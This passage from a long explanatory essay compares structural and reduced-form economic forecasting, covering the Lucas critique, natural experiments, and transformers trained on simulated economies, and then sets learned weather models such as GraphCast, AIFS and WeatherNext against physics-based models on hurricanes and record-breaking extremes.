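so each unit of tax raises the price by d/(b + d). With a = 100, b = 2, c = 10 and d = 1, the price without a tax is 30 and people buy 40 units. A tax of 6 raises the price by 6 × 1/3 = 2, to 32. Sellers keep 26, and sales fall to 36.

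Suppose a developer has records only from years without the tax, when the price was (a − c)/(b + d). A model trained on incomes, harvests and prices could learn that b + d = 3 and forecast every price perfectly. But b = 1 and d = 2 would fit the same prices, and with those values the tax would raise the price by 4 instead of 2. More years of tax-free prices would not help determine which values are right.

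Records of quantities can help, if something shifts one side of the market and not the other:

| Year | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 40 |
| Bad harvest (c falls by 9) | 33 | 34 |
| High incomes (a rises by 9) | 33 | 43 |
| Bad harvest and high incomes | 36 | 37 |

The bad harvest doesn't change how much buyers want at each price, so the fall of 6 units for a price rise of 3 gives b = 2. High incomes don't change sellers' costs, so the rise of 3 units for a price rise of 3 gives d = 1. Economists call recovering b and d in this way identification. Comparing the ordinary year with the last row gives a slope of −3/6, or −0.5, which matches neither buyers' nor sellers' response to price.

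The method fails if the weather that ruins the harvest also keeps shoppers at home. Heckman points out that when researchers make just enough assumptions to identify a model, the data cannot test those assumptions. Critics have long found such assumptions hard to believe. Heckman reports that T. C. Liu argued in 1960 that, according to economic theory, each equation should include many more variables, leaving few that affect only one side of a market. Liu concluded that economists should forecast with reduced forms and give up on predicting the effects of new policies.

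Even with the right slopes, the forecast depends on people treating the tax like any other price change. In a study published in 2009, Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft tested this in an American shop that normally added sales tax at the till. When they put tax-inclusive prices on the shelves, sales of the labelled products fell by about 8%, which suggests that customers had been partly ignoring the tax. Heckman makes the same point about risk. If a government introduced random taxes into a market that had never faced such uncertainty, no past variation would show how people would respond.

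None of this is necessary when the policy has been tried before. If the government has already imposed the tax and other conditions are similar, Heckman says, forecasters can predict its effect by looking up what happened last time.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) extended Marschak's argument to people's expectations. Lucas accepted that the large economic models of his day forecast well over short periods. But he argued that this success was no evidence that they could be used to compare policies, because people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. A change in policy therefore also changes the equations that describe those decisions.

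One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. If a machine costs $1,000 and loses 15% of its value each year, and the firm borrows at 14% a year, using the machine for a year costs $140 in interest and $150 in lost value, or $290 in total. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of machines now and in future, so the cost of a year's use also falls by 10%, to $261. If the credit lasts only this year, the firm pays $900 for a new machine and $126 in interest. At the end of the year it owns a machine worth $850, because new ones cost $1,000 again. The year's use therefore costs $900 + $126 − $850 = $176. The temporary credit saves the firm $114, almost four times the $29 saved by the permanent one.

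The standard estimates, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated every change in the credit as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is in force for about one year after about five years without it. In his simplified model, introducing it has roughly 4.5 times the effect that the standard method predicts, partly because firms postpone purchases while they wait for it to return. Hall and Jorgenson had derived their equation from economic theory, but that theory left out what firms expected.

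Lucas's most famous example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. He proposed that sellers cannot immediately tell whether a higher price for their own product reflects stronger demand for it or a rise in all prices, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%. If people expect 2% inflation and the actual rate varies between 1% and 3%, output rises reliably with inflation, from 0.5% below normal to 0.5% above. A government that extrapolated this pattern to 6% inflation would expect output to stay 2% above normal. But once people came to expect 6%, output would return to normal.

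Lucas noticed that forecasters kept their models accurate by refitting them and correcting for recent errors. An AI developer who retrains a model every month does much the same thing. Retraining helps with next month's forecast, but it can't show how people will respond to a policy that hasn't started. Lucas thought that no model, including a structural one, could ever forecast how people would respond to a series of unannounced decisions that followed no rule.

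### How often do past patterns break?

The critique establishes that relations can break, but not how often they do or how badly. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, changed its policy to bring down inflation. If expectations had adjusted immediately, the Phillips curve should have shifted. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little evidence of a direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence of a direct effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Perhaps bond traders revised their expectations quickly, while wages and prices took longer to adjust.

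Larger policy changes seem to have had clearer effects. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied annual data from Britain (1857–1987) and the United States (1892–1987). Their wage equations shifted substantially when inflation began to behave differently. The two main shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the breakdown of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s.

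Heckman calls the evidence for Lucas's explanation of unstable models mixed, and says that the oil and other supply shocks of the 1970s certainly disrupted those models. He does not think that structural models solved the problem either. By the end of the century, structural models had produced few stable estimates, and economists widely doubted the estimates that existed. A forecaster facing a small policy change might therefore do better with an accurate statistical pattern than with a structural model whose mechanism is in doubt.

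### The credibility revolution

The best-known failure of economists' methods came in evaluating a job programme. In the 1970s the National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs to disadvantaged Americans chosen by lottery from those eligible. Robert LaLonde compared men who got the jobs with men who lost the lottery, and found that the programme had raised yearly earnings by about $900. He then repeated the comparison using men from national surveys in place of those who had lost the lottery, as a researcher without an experiment would have to do.

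The men in one survey earned about $15,000 a year more than the participants, mainly because they had already been better off. In his 1986 paper, LaLonde applied the usual statistical corrections for such differences. The estimates varied by thousands of dollars depending on the comparison group and the method, and some estimates that passed the standard checks still did not match the experimental result.

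LaLonde's results counted against simple regressions as much as against more elaborate models of who enters a programme, and they favoured assigning people by lottery. In 2010, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke credited research design with a "credibility revolution" in economics. They argued that economists had earned more trust by running experiments or finding natural experiments, in which an accident or an administrative rule determines who is treated, much as a lottery would.

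Angrist and Victor Lavy found a natural experiment in Israeli schools, where a rule capped classes at 40 pupils. A year group of 40 could form a single class, but a year group of 41 had to split into two classes of about 20. One extra pupil otherwise makes little difference to a school, so comparing schools on either side of the cut-off helps to isolate the effect of smaller classes. Angrist and Lavy didn't need a theory of how children learn. Readers could see where the evidence came from and argue about whether the two groups of schools were alike.

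This approach deals directly with the hidden differences that caused trouble in the invented hospital, but a result from 41 pupils in Israel may not apply to a reduction from 25 to 20 elsewhere. Heckman complains that such studies tend to stand alone, because without a shared model they are hard to combine or to apply to untried policies.

### The structural reply

Two of the replies to Angrist and Pischke appeared in the same journal issue. Michael Keane, who builds structural models of people's careers, argued that natural experiments also depend on assumptions, and that the difference is that structural researchers state more of theirs. Suppose a lottery decides which young men the army drafts, and a researcher uses it to estimate how military service affects later earnings. Employers might avoid training men whose lottery numbers make them likely to be drafted. The lottery would then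 affect earnings through both military service and training, and the researcher would need some account of how employers behave to separate the two effects.

Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston defended merger simulation, which competition authorities use to predict whether two firms would raise prices if they merged. Angrist and Pischke preferred to study prices after past mergers. Nevo and Whinston replied that a proposed merger may differ from any earlier one in its products, rivals and costs. Past mergers are also a selected sample, like the defendants whom judges released, because authorities try to block the mergers they consider most harmful.

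Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, attributes much of the dispute to confusion over terms. In the textbook sense, a reduced form is the result of solving a structural model for its outcomes, like the equation for the tax-free price. It can predict the effects of changes that leave the solution intact, such as another bad harvest. But many economists use "reduced-form" for any study based on a natural experiment. Haile points out that such a study estimates the effect of changing one thing while holding others fixed, which requires a model of how the data arose. He therefore counts all causal inference as a special case of structural estimation.

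The distinction between describing data and estimating effects matters. Someone who compared only the ordinary and high-income years in the tax example would find that people buy more when the price rises. Haile uses a similar case to show that adding control variables can make a meaningless result look robust. Researchers cannot learn from any statistical summary that demand and supply are separate things. But calling a sound design "causal" and a sound model "structural" adds no information, because researchers use both to estimate what happens under do(policy).

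### Forecasts that met the facts

Economists can test a structural model by recording its forecast before a policy or product arrives. Daniel McFadden did this for BART, the rail system that opened around San Francisco in the 1970s. His team surveyed commuters before the trains were running and estimated how they weighed cost against travel time when choosing between cars and buses. It then treated the train as a new combination of cost, time and other features. The model predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, and 6.2% did. An official forecast was 15%. McFadden later said he had been lucky to come so close, given the uncertainty in his estimates.

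His basic formula, the logit model, gives option j a share of

exp(vⱼ) / [exp(v₁) + … + exp(vₙ)],

where v measures how attractive an option is. This imposes a strong assumption, that a new option draws customers from all the old ones in proportion to their shares. Suppose half of a town drives and half takes a red bus. If the town adds an identical blue bus, the formula predicts that a third will drive, a third will take red buses and a third blue. In reality the drivers would probably keep driving. McFadden knew of this problem and helped to develop models that avoid it, but somebody first has to recognise that the two buses are alike.

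Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested a structural model against an experiment in a 2006 paper. Mexico's Progresa programme paid poor families to keep their children in school, and the government introduced it in randomly chosen villages first. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions without using any data from after the subsidy began. Nobody in their data had been paid to attend school, but the wages children could earn varied from place to place. A subsidy reduces the cost of attending school much as a lower child wage does, so the wage differences provided the link between old and new variation that Marschak's method requires.

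The predicted effects tracked the experimental results. Todd and Wolpin published after the experiment was over, so this was a less demanding test than McFadden's, but they could also use the model to predict the effects of policies that the experiment hadn't tried. It predicted that moving money from the early grades, which nearly all children attended anyway, to later ones would produce more schooling at a similar cost. No village had tried this, so the experimental results support the prediction only indirectly.

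Merger simulations have a more mixed record. Craig Peters compared simulations of American airline mergers in the 1980s with later fares and found that the standard method often predicted poorly. The simulations accounted for the merged airlines' greater market power, but much of the error seemed to come from changes in costs or in how airlines competed, which the simulations held fixed. Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven examined a merger between sellers of painkillers in Sweden. Their model predicted that the merging firms would raise prices by about a third, and prices rose by about 40%. It predicted the behaviour of individual firms less accurately.

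A broader comparison comes from experiments on risky choices. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives a standard formula for the certain payment that a person would accept instead of a lottery paying zᵢ with probability pᵢ:

value = (Σ pᵢ zᵢ^α)^(1/α).

Suppose a person values a 50% chance of $100 at $25. Then α is 0.5, and the formula predicts that the same person will value a 50% chance of $400 at $100. A flexible network trained only on prizes up to $100 has much less basis for predicting this value. But the formula will be wrong everywhere if people don't weigh risks in this way.

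Liang reports that Andrews and colleagues found that black-box algorithms predicted better within the setting that supplied their training data, while economic models predicted better in new settings. The economic models had this advantage when the new setting contained different lotteries, so that the models had to extrapolate. Gechter and colleagues similarly found that structural models gave better recommendations for cash-transfer programmes in new places. Liang cautions that researchers don't yet know how general the pattern is.

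Economic models can also fit data too easily. Liang describes a measure of how much a model rules out, from 0 for a model that can fit anything to 1 for a very restrictive one. A popular version of prospect theory, which assumes people may misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, scored only 0.28 on two-outcome lotteries. Its excellent fit to them is therefore weak evidence that people think this way.

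### Estimating only what the decision needs

Marschak had already seen that a policymaker rarely needs to know the whole mechanism. If a government fixes the price of bread, it can work out the effect on consumers from the demand curve alone. Heckman later used the name Marschak's maxim for the principle of choosing the question first and then estimating only the combination of parameters needed to answer it.

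Chetty developed the idea in 2009 under the name "sufficient statistics". In the tax example, the tax stops some sales that would have benefited both buyer and seller. The value of those lost benefits is

½ × tax × fall in quantity = ½ × 6 × 4 = 12.

If a reliable natural experiment shows that sales fall by 4, economists can calculate the loss without knowing b or d. If b were 1 and d were 2, sales would also fall by 4 and the loss would still be 12. But the price would rise by 4 rather than 2, so buyers would bear more of the tax. Deciding whom to compensate therefore requires more information than the fall in sales.

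Theory determines which number to measure, and economists can measure it using a natural experiment with few further assumptions. But the number may change with the policy. If demand is not a straight line, the response to a tax of 6 may not accurately predict the response to a tax of 60. And if nobody has tried a tax, there may be no response to measure, so economists would again need the two slopes.

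An AI adviser could follow the same maxim. A hospital deciding whether to offer one treatment may need only a good trial of that treatment. If it plans a new combination of drugs, it needs some reason to think that their separate effects will carry over to the combination, so it helps to understand more of the mechanism.

### Game-playing programs as structural models

Mitsuru Igami connected the economists' methods to AI in a 2020 paper on three game-playing programs. He started from a kind of structural estimation that John Rust had used in 1987 to study the decisions of the man who maintained the buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust observed when the man replaced engines, assumed he was trying to keep long-run costs low, and found the costs that best explained his decisions. An economist can use those costs to predict what the man would do if engines became more expensive.

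In Igami's reading, the chess program Deep Blue used a hand-tuned formula for the value of a position, much as some economists choose a model's numbers by judgment. Bonanza, which plays the Japanese game shogi, adjusted its formula until a search using the formula reproduced professionals' moves, which is close to Rust's method. The original AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then estimated the value of positions from simulated games between copies of an improved network. This resembles another method economists use for dynamic decisions.

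The comparison shows that a structural model can use experts' choices as its data, as inverse reinforcement learning does. But all three programs were given the rules of their games. An economist who knows exactly what buyers want must still work out how sellers and rivals will react, so the programs' success doesn't show that similar methods would work on an economy.

### Can a transformer meet the Lucas critique?

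Gupta and Imas ran a more direct test in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. They simulated economies with the New Keynesian model, a standard set of equations linking output, inflation and interest rates. They trained the transformer on data from economies with various parameter values, then tested it on values that were not in the training data.

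The transformer followed the simulated economy closely over 50 periods. Its mean squared error was about a tenth that of a linear reduced-form model, the kind Lucas had criticised. Gupta and Imas also tested the transformer on single shocks to the simulated economy, such as an unexpected change in interest rates. It usually got the direction of the first response right and its size roughly right, but its later forecasts swung too much and sometimes had the wrong sign. Gupta and Imas concluded that the transformer had learned something that carried over to nearby policies but had not learned the full mechanism, so the Lucas critique still applies.

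The transformer had an advantage in the first comparison because its inputs included the economy's parameters and shocks, which nobody observes in a real economy. After readers pointed this out, Gupta and Imas ran a second experiment in which the transformer saw only the economic variables. It still clearly beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden conditions from noisy data. That result is more relevant, although a Kalman filter with the correct equations would be very hard to beat in a simple linear economy. The second experiment shows that the transformer could learn useful structure from data, but it doesn't show that the transformer found structure an economist with the right model would miss.

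Training on many simulated economies also makes a new policy more likely to resemble those in the training data. If the data include central banks that respond weakly and strongly to inflation, a held-out bank may fall between them. The transformer has then been trained on examples of people adjusting their expectations to many policies, which is the information that Lucas said was missing from a single historical record. This answers the critique when such data exist, but real history contains far fewer policy regimes, and *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) notes that quarterly economic series rarely exceed a few hundred observations.

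That paper makes up for the shortage by generating millions of artificial datasets from a structural model and mixing them with real data to train a transformer. The real data can correct some of the structural model's mistakes. But for a policy that appears only in the artificial data, the transformer's forecast can have no better basis than the structural model itself. A blog post with the same title, *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, discusses whether more data and computing power could overcome the Lucas critique. It says that, at least by the standard definitions, causal inference is not just a special case of prediction.

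### Replacing equations with language

Some AI researchers expect language models to succeed where models of numerical data cannot. They argue that households and firms form expectations by reading the news, listening to central bankers and talking to each other, so a model that uses only past inflation data detects a change later than they do. In early 2020, a language model could have inferred from reports of a new virus that lockdowns would disrupt supply and that governments would spend heavily, and so predicted inflation. Economists have also written at length about past crises and hypothetical future ones, so few realistic policies would be completely unlike anything in the text a language model learned from.

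The argument is strongest on the shortage of data. There has been only one Covid pandemic, but there are thousands of accounts of it, and many explain why people acted as they did. Structural models also often had to be small or simple to be practical to use, and language models no longer do. But the inflation example benefits from hindsight. Professional forecasters read the same news, and in December 2020 the Federal Reserve's policymakers still typically expected inflation below 2% for 2021, when it in fact exceeded 5%. A language model could have beaten them only by reasoning better from the text than the people who wrote it. Testing whether a model can do this requires forecasts of events it hasn't read about.

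Language models could also play the people inside an economic model. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, by Han, Li and colleagues, describes simulated economies in which artificial households, firms and banks form beliefs and act on them. Their actions produce new prices, and sometimes new rules, and they then respond to these. In a simulation of the machinery credit, for instance, each firm would have to judge whether the credit will last. Expectations could then change with the policy, as Lucas wanted, without an economist writing an equation for them.

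Such a simulation keeps the market's structure but replaces hand-written decision rules with learned behaviour. It will mislead if the artificial firms don't behave like real ones, and Han and colleagues report that language models show systematic biases in economic decisions. They find that existing work concentrates on the simpler kinds of simulated economy. Researchers have largely yet to build simulations that have evolving institutions and are continually corrected against real events.

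### Reduced-form models don't copy economists

Reduced-form and structural models of the tax both use data on prices and quantities, and the structural model adds assumptions about how those data arose. A reduced-form model resembles imitation learning in that neither requires an explicit mechanism, but imitation learning would use economists' verdicts as its training data. The economists' dispute is about the form of a model and the evidence for it, not about whether to copy experts. The success of natural experiments therefore doesn't support imitation, and the Lucas critique doesn't directly count against it.

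The buyers, firms and parents in these models are also part of the system, rather than experts advising on it. A network that imitates how shoppers respond to prices is therefore modelling the economy. It would be modelling economists if it instead imitated their forecasts of how shoppers respond.

An imitator of economists might even handle a new policy better than a reduced-form model does. Economists can say straight away that firms will bring purchases forward if a tax credit is about to expire, and a model trained on their reasoning could apply the same idea to a credit that nobody has tried. The quality of its advice would depend on which economists it copied. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that higher inflation would not lower unemployment permanently, when the leading forecasting models implied that it would. An imitator would have repeated the models'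 mistake if it had copied the economists who used them, but not if it had copied Friedman.

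## Weather forecasting with and without the equations of physics

Economists argue about mechanisms partly because nobody knows the equations of an economy. Meteorologists know the main equations of the atmosphere and have forecast with them since the 1950s. In the past few years, neural networks that contain none of these equations have begun to outperform physics-based models on most measures. Both kinds of model are used to predict the same outcomes, and meteorologists can check within days which was closer.

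### From weather maps to simulation

In the early twentieth century, forecasters worked largely from experience. They plotted the day's observations on a map, judged how the areas of high and low pressure would move, and recalled what weather had followed similar patterns. But close matches are rare. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of northern-hemisphere weather for two states that closely resembled each other, and found no really good pair.

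The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate the weather instead. While serving with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War, he worked out by hand how the pressure over central Europe should have changed during six hours of 20 May 1910. His answer, published in 1922, was a rise of 145 hectopascals, about the difference between normal air pressure and the pressure in the eye of the strongest typhoon on record. The real pressure had hardly changed. The error came from small inconsistencies between his wind and pressure readings, not from the equations. These inconsistencies produced huge spurious waves in the calculation, and Peter Lynch later showed that smoothing the readings first gives a reasonable forecast.

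In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann used ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to make four 24-hour forecasts for North America. They solved a simplified equation for the rotation of the air about five kilometres up. This equation excludes the waves that had ruined Richardson's result. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, as long as the period it covered.

The American weather service began routine computer forecasts in 1955. At first they were no better than the charts forecasters drew by hand. By around 1960 the computed charts of high-altitude winds were generally better than the hand-drawn ones, and computer forecasts of ground-level weather overtook manual ones later. Forecasters increasingly spent their time interpreting and correcting the computer's output, as they still do.

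### How a physics model makes a forecast

A forecast starts with an estimate of the present temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at millions of points around the globe. Instruments cover only some of these points, so forecasting centres take their own most recent short forecast and correct it with new observations, a process called data assimilation. Suppose the last forecast gives 20 °C at some point, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 23 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error:

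(20/1² + 23/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 20.6 °C.

Real systems do this for all points and variables together, so a satellite reading of humidity can also correct the wind.

The model then uses the equations to calculate the state a few minutes later. One equation describes how wind carries heat. If the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second, and the air gets 1 °C colder with every 100 kilometres towards the east, in ten minutes the wind brings in air from 6 kilometres away and the temperature rises by 0.06 °C. Other equations describe changes in mass, energy and moisture, and relate the wind to pressure differences and the Earth's rotation. The model repeats the calculation from the new state. A ten-day forecast takes 1,440 ten-minute steps.

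Even a physics model has fitted parts. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than the spacing between its grid points, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas and adjust the constants to fit observations.

Because small errors in the starting state grow, forecasting centres also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If it rains in 20 of 50 forecasts, the estimated chance of rain is 40%.

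### How a network learns the next state

GraphCast replaces the many short steps with a few long ones. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses its prediction as the next input, and 40 repetitions give a ten-day forecast. Its developers trained it to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the weather that followed. This makes it a world model, though it has no input for actions.

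Developers need complete states of the atmosphere to train such a network, but observations from past decades have gaps, such as the wind over parts of the Pacific in 1979. GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by running a single modern physics model through past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations from the time. The reconstruction relies more on the physics model where there were few instruments.

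*GraphCast* (2022), published in *Science* in 2023, reports that its network significantly outperformed the most accurate single-forecast physics-based systems on 90% of 1,380 targets and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

Training on squared error has a side effect that matters for extremes. If tomorrow's temperature will be either 38 °C or 42 °C, with equal chances, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 40 °C, which will not happen. Newer networks such as Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 produce ensembles instead. WeatherNext 2 learns by minimising a score called the CRPS:

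average distance between the forecasts and the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of forecasts.

Two forecasts of 40 °C score 2 − 0 = 2 whether the temperature turns out to be 38 °C or 42 °C. One forecast of each possible temperature scores 2 − ½ × 4 = 0. Lower is better, so training now favours an ensemble that includes both possibilities.

### Results in routine use

On 25 February 2025 ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics model, and it added an ensemble version in July. ECMWF reported that AIFS outperformed physics models by up to 20% on some measures. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that AIFS also forecast the paths of storms better than ECMWF's physics model in the 2025 hurricane season. But its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple estimate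 from past storms. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the strength error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applies to the single forecast but not yet to the ensemble.

A storm's path depends mostly on winds over a large area, while its strength also depends on processes in and around its core. Global data are too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds, so a network trained on them learns to understate those winds.

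Google DeepMind solved much of this problem with different training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a 10-megabyte database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 335 for GenCast and 370 for ECMWF's physics ensemble. The physics ensemble was that accurate only about 3.75 days ahead, so the network gave about 30 hours more warning. Its three-day wind-speed forecasts were also 3.75 knots (7 kilometres an hour) more accurate than those of HAFS, an American physics model built for hurricanes.

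The network also did better at predicting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within a day. Alet and colleagues measured this with

correct warnings / (correct warnings + false alarms + missed events),

which rose from just under 0.3 for the leading operational models to 0.5. Speed helps with rare events too. An ensemble of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no example of an event with a 1% probability, whereas an ensemble of 1,000 should contain about ten. The network can produce 1,000 forecasts in minutes.

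The physics models were still useful. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) rely heavily on averages of several models. When Alet and colleagues added their network to these averages, track forecasts improved by 28% on average and strength forecasts by 6%. The NHC's average of other models beat the network alone on strength at longer lead times. Google DeepMind released the network openly in August 2026 with the announcement *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, so outside researchers can test it themselves.

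NHC forecasters received experimental forecasts from the network during the 2025 Atlantic season and began to use them in official forecasts. According to Lowry, the network's track forecasts were more accurate than the NHC's official ones at most lead times in 2025 and again in 2026. Up to 6 September 2026, its five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% better. Its forecasts of storm strength were only as accurate as the NHC's, and both were less accurate than those of HCCA, a program that combines several models and corrects their biases.

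The network had a widely reported success in October, when Hurricane Isaias struck Florida near Destin. The network had forecast this from the start, while conventional models had first pointed to south-eastern Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). One landfall is little evidence, and Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had ten hurricanes, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026), so the evidence from 2026 comes mainly from there.

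The experts in these comparisons could see the network's forecasts. They may have given them too little weight, but Lowry explains that the NHC also deliberately gives up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes, because officials plan evacuations around its forecasts. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, the network had much smaller track errors than the NHC, but at first its forecasts shifted far more. A network trained to copy the official forecasts would probably have learned the NHC's skill but also its habit of avoiding sudden changes.

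### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A physics model uses the same equations for a record storm as for a breeze. Nothing guarantees that the patterns a neural network has learned will hold for both, so researchers have tested networks on weather beyond the range of their training data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model. They deleted every state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly meant every cyclone of Category 3 or above. Because this removed a quarter of the data, they trained other versions for comparison, leaving the strong storms in and deleting a random quarter instead. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached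 Category 5, the highest, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

The networks trained on strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In the other networks' forecasts, the storms intensified for about a day, then almost stopped intensifying near the limit of the training data, with pressures barely dropping below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started these networks from a storm that had already passed the limit, the networks forecast that it would weaken. Yet they forecast global weather and the paths of cyclones as well as the networks trained on strong storms did, so a developer who looked only at the usual scores would have had no warning of the failure.

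Forecasts were better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean. A network trained without strong storms from the western Pacific could still forecast many Category 5 storms there, presumably because it had learned from those in the Atlantic. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help in the same way. Their pressures can be just as low, but different processes drive them.

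In the Dubai floods of April 2024, rainfall around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 in the training data of the neural networks GraphCast and AIFS. Both networks forecast the storm accurately up to eight days ahead, as Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. The training data contained storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the networks learned from these storms and find no evidence that they extrapolated from weaker ones. A network may therefore cope with an event that is new to one place but fail on one that is new to the whole planet. ECMWF's physics model also forecast the flood well, so the event doesn't show which approach is better.

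### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In April 2026 Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published the first global test of AI forecasts on record-breaking weather, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each place and calendar month, they counted any value beyond the extremes of 1979–2017 as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records in 2020, and tens of thousands for cold and wind. GraphCast and two other networks, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly beat ECMWF's physics model on ordinary days, but the physics model beat all of them on records at almost every lead time. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as though their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation.

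Other researchers replied that judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken can favour a worse forecaster. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 41 °C. A forecaster who always says 39, the average, has a mean squared error of 5. One who always says 42 has a mean squared error of 14, but when the record is broken, the second forecaster is exactly right and the first is 3 degrees too low. A network trained on squared error also learns to predict the average, so it will underestimate records even if it has learned the correct probabilities.

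Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem by selecting the cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record, and the physics model still did better. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reached the opposite result by first converting each model's single forecasts into probabilities, using what had happened after similar forecasts. GraphCast then beat the physics model for every variable, type of record and lead time. The conversion uses the outcomes being tested, so this comparison measures how much information the forecasts contain, not how well someone could have used them at the time.

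Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) best explain the disagreement in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Zhongwei Zhang also led the April study. The team scored the same forecasts in several ways. The physics model tended to win when they counted only the days when records fell, and the networks generally won when they also counted false alarms. The networks missed too many records, while the physics model predicted more records that didn't happen. No score was neutral, and one that favoured the networks can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

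Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids much of this difficulty. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared AI ensembles with a physics ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They included a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue the raw output.

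| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records that occurred for every 100 forecast | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics | 39–45% | 148 | – |
| ECMWF physics, corrected | 9–16% | 72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a record fell and 0 if it didn't. The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. With the correction, the physics ensemble missed fewer records, but only because it predicted too many. Both networks predicted close to the right number.

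Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested whether this advantage lasts as records become more extreme. They measured how far each record was broken in units of the usual year-to-year variation in that month's extremes. If the old record is 40 °C and the variation is 1.5 degrees, a temperature of 43 °C is two units beyond it. The four learned ensembles beat ECMWF's on heat and cold at almost every margin and lead time, and their advantage grew with the margin for heat but shrank for wind. The choice of reference data also mattered. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined older single forecasts, changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking.

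Zhang and colleagues' warning therefore still applies to the raw output of networks that issue a single averaged forecast, but for heat it doesn't apply to the newer ensembles. The evidence on wind is less favourable. All these records are also local. A temperature that is new to Siberia may be common in Spain, so a network can do well on such records without extrapolating beyond its training data. The two studies of ensembles used networks trained on the full historical data. Neither repeated the experiment that FourCastNet failed, so they don't show whether an ensemble would forecast a cyclone stronger than any in its training data.

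### Do the networks respond as the atmosphere would?

A network might forecast well by learning only which weather patterns usually follow which, so good forecasts don't establish that it has learned physics. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran Pangu-Weather through four classic experiments from atmospheric theory that resemble nothing in its training data. In one of them, they added a constant source of heat in the tropics. The network produced the pattern of winds and pressure that theory predicts near the heating, along with large waves that spread towards the poles. They conclude that the network encodes realistic physics. Adding heat is an intervention, so the result is stronger evidence than another accurate forecast.

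Other tests were less favourable. In a strong cyclone, a little above the surface, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances two outward effects:

inward push = V²/r + fV,

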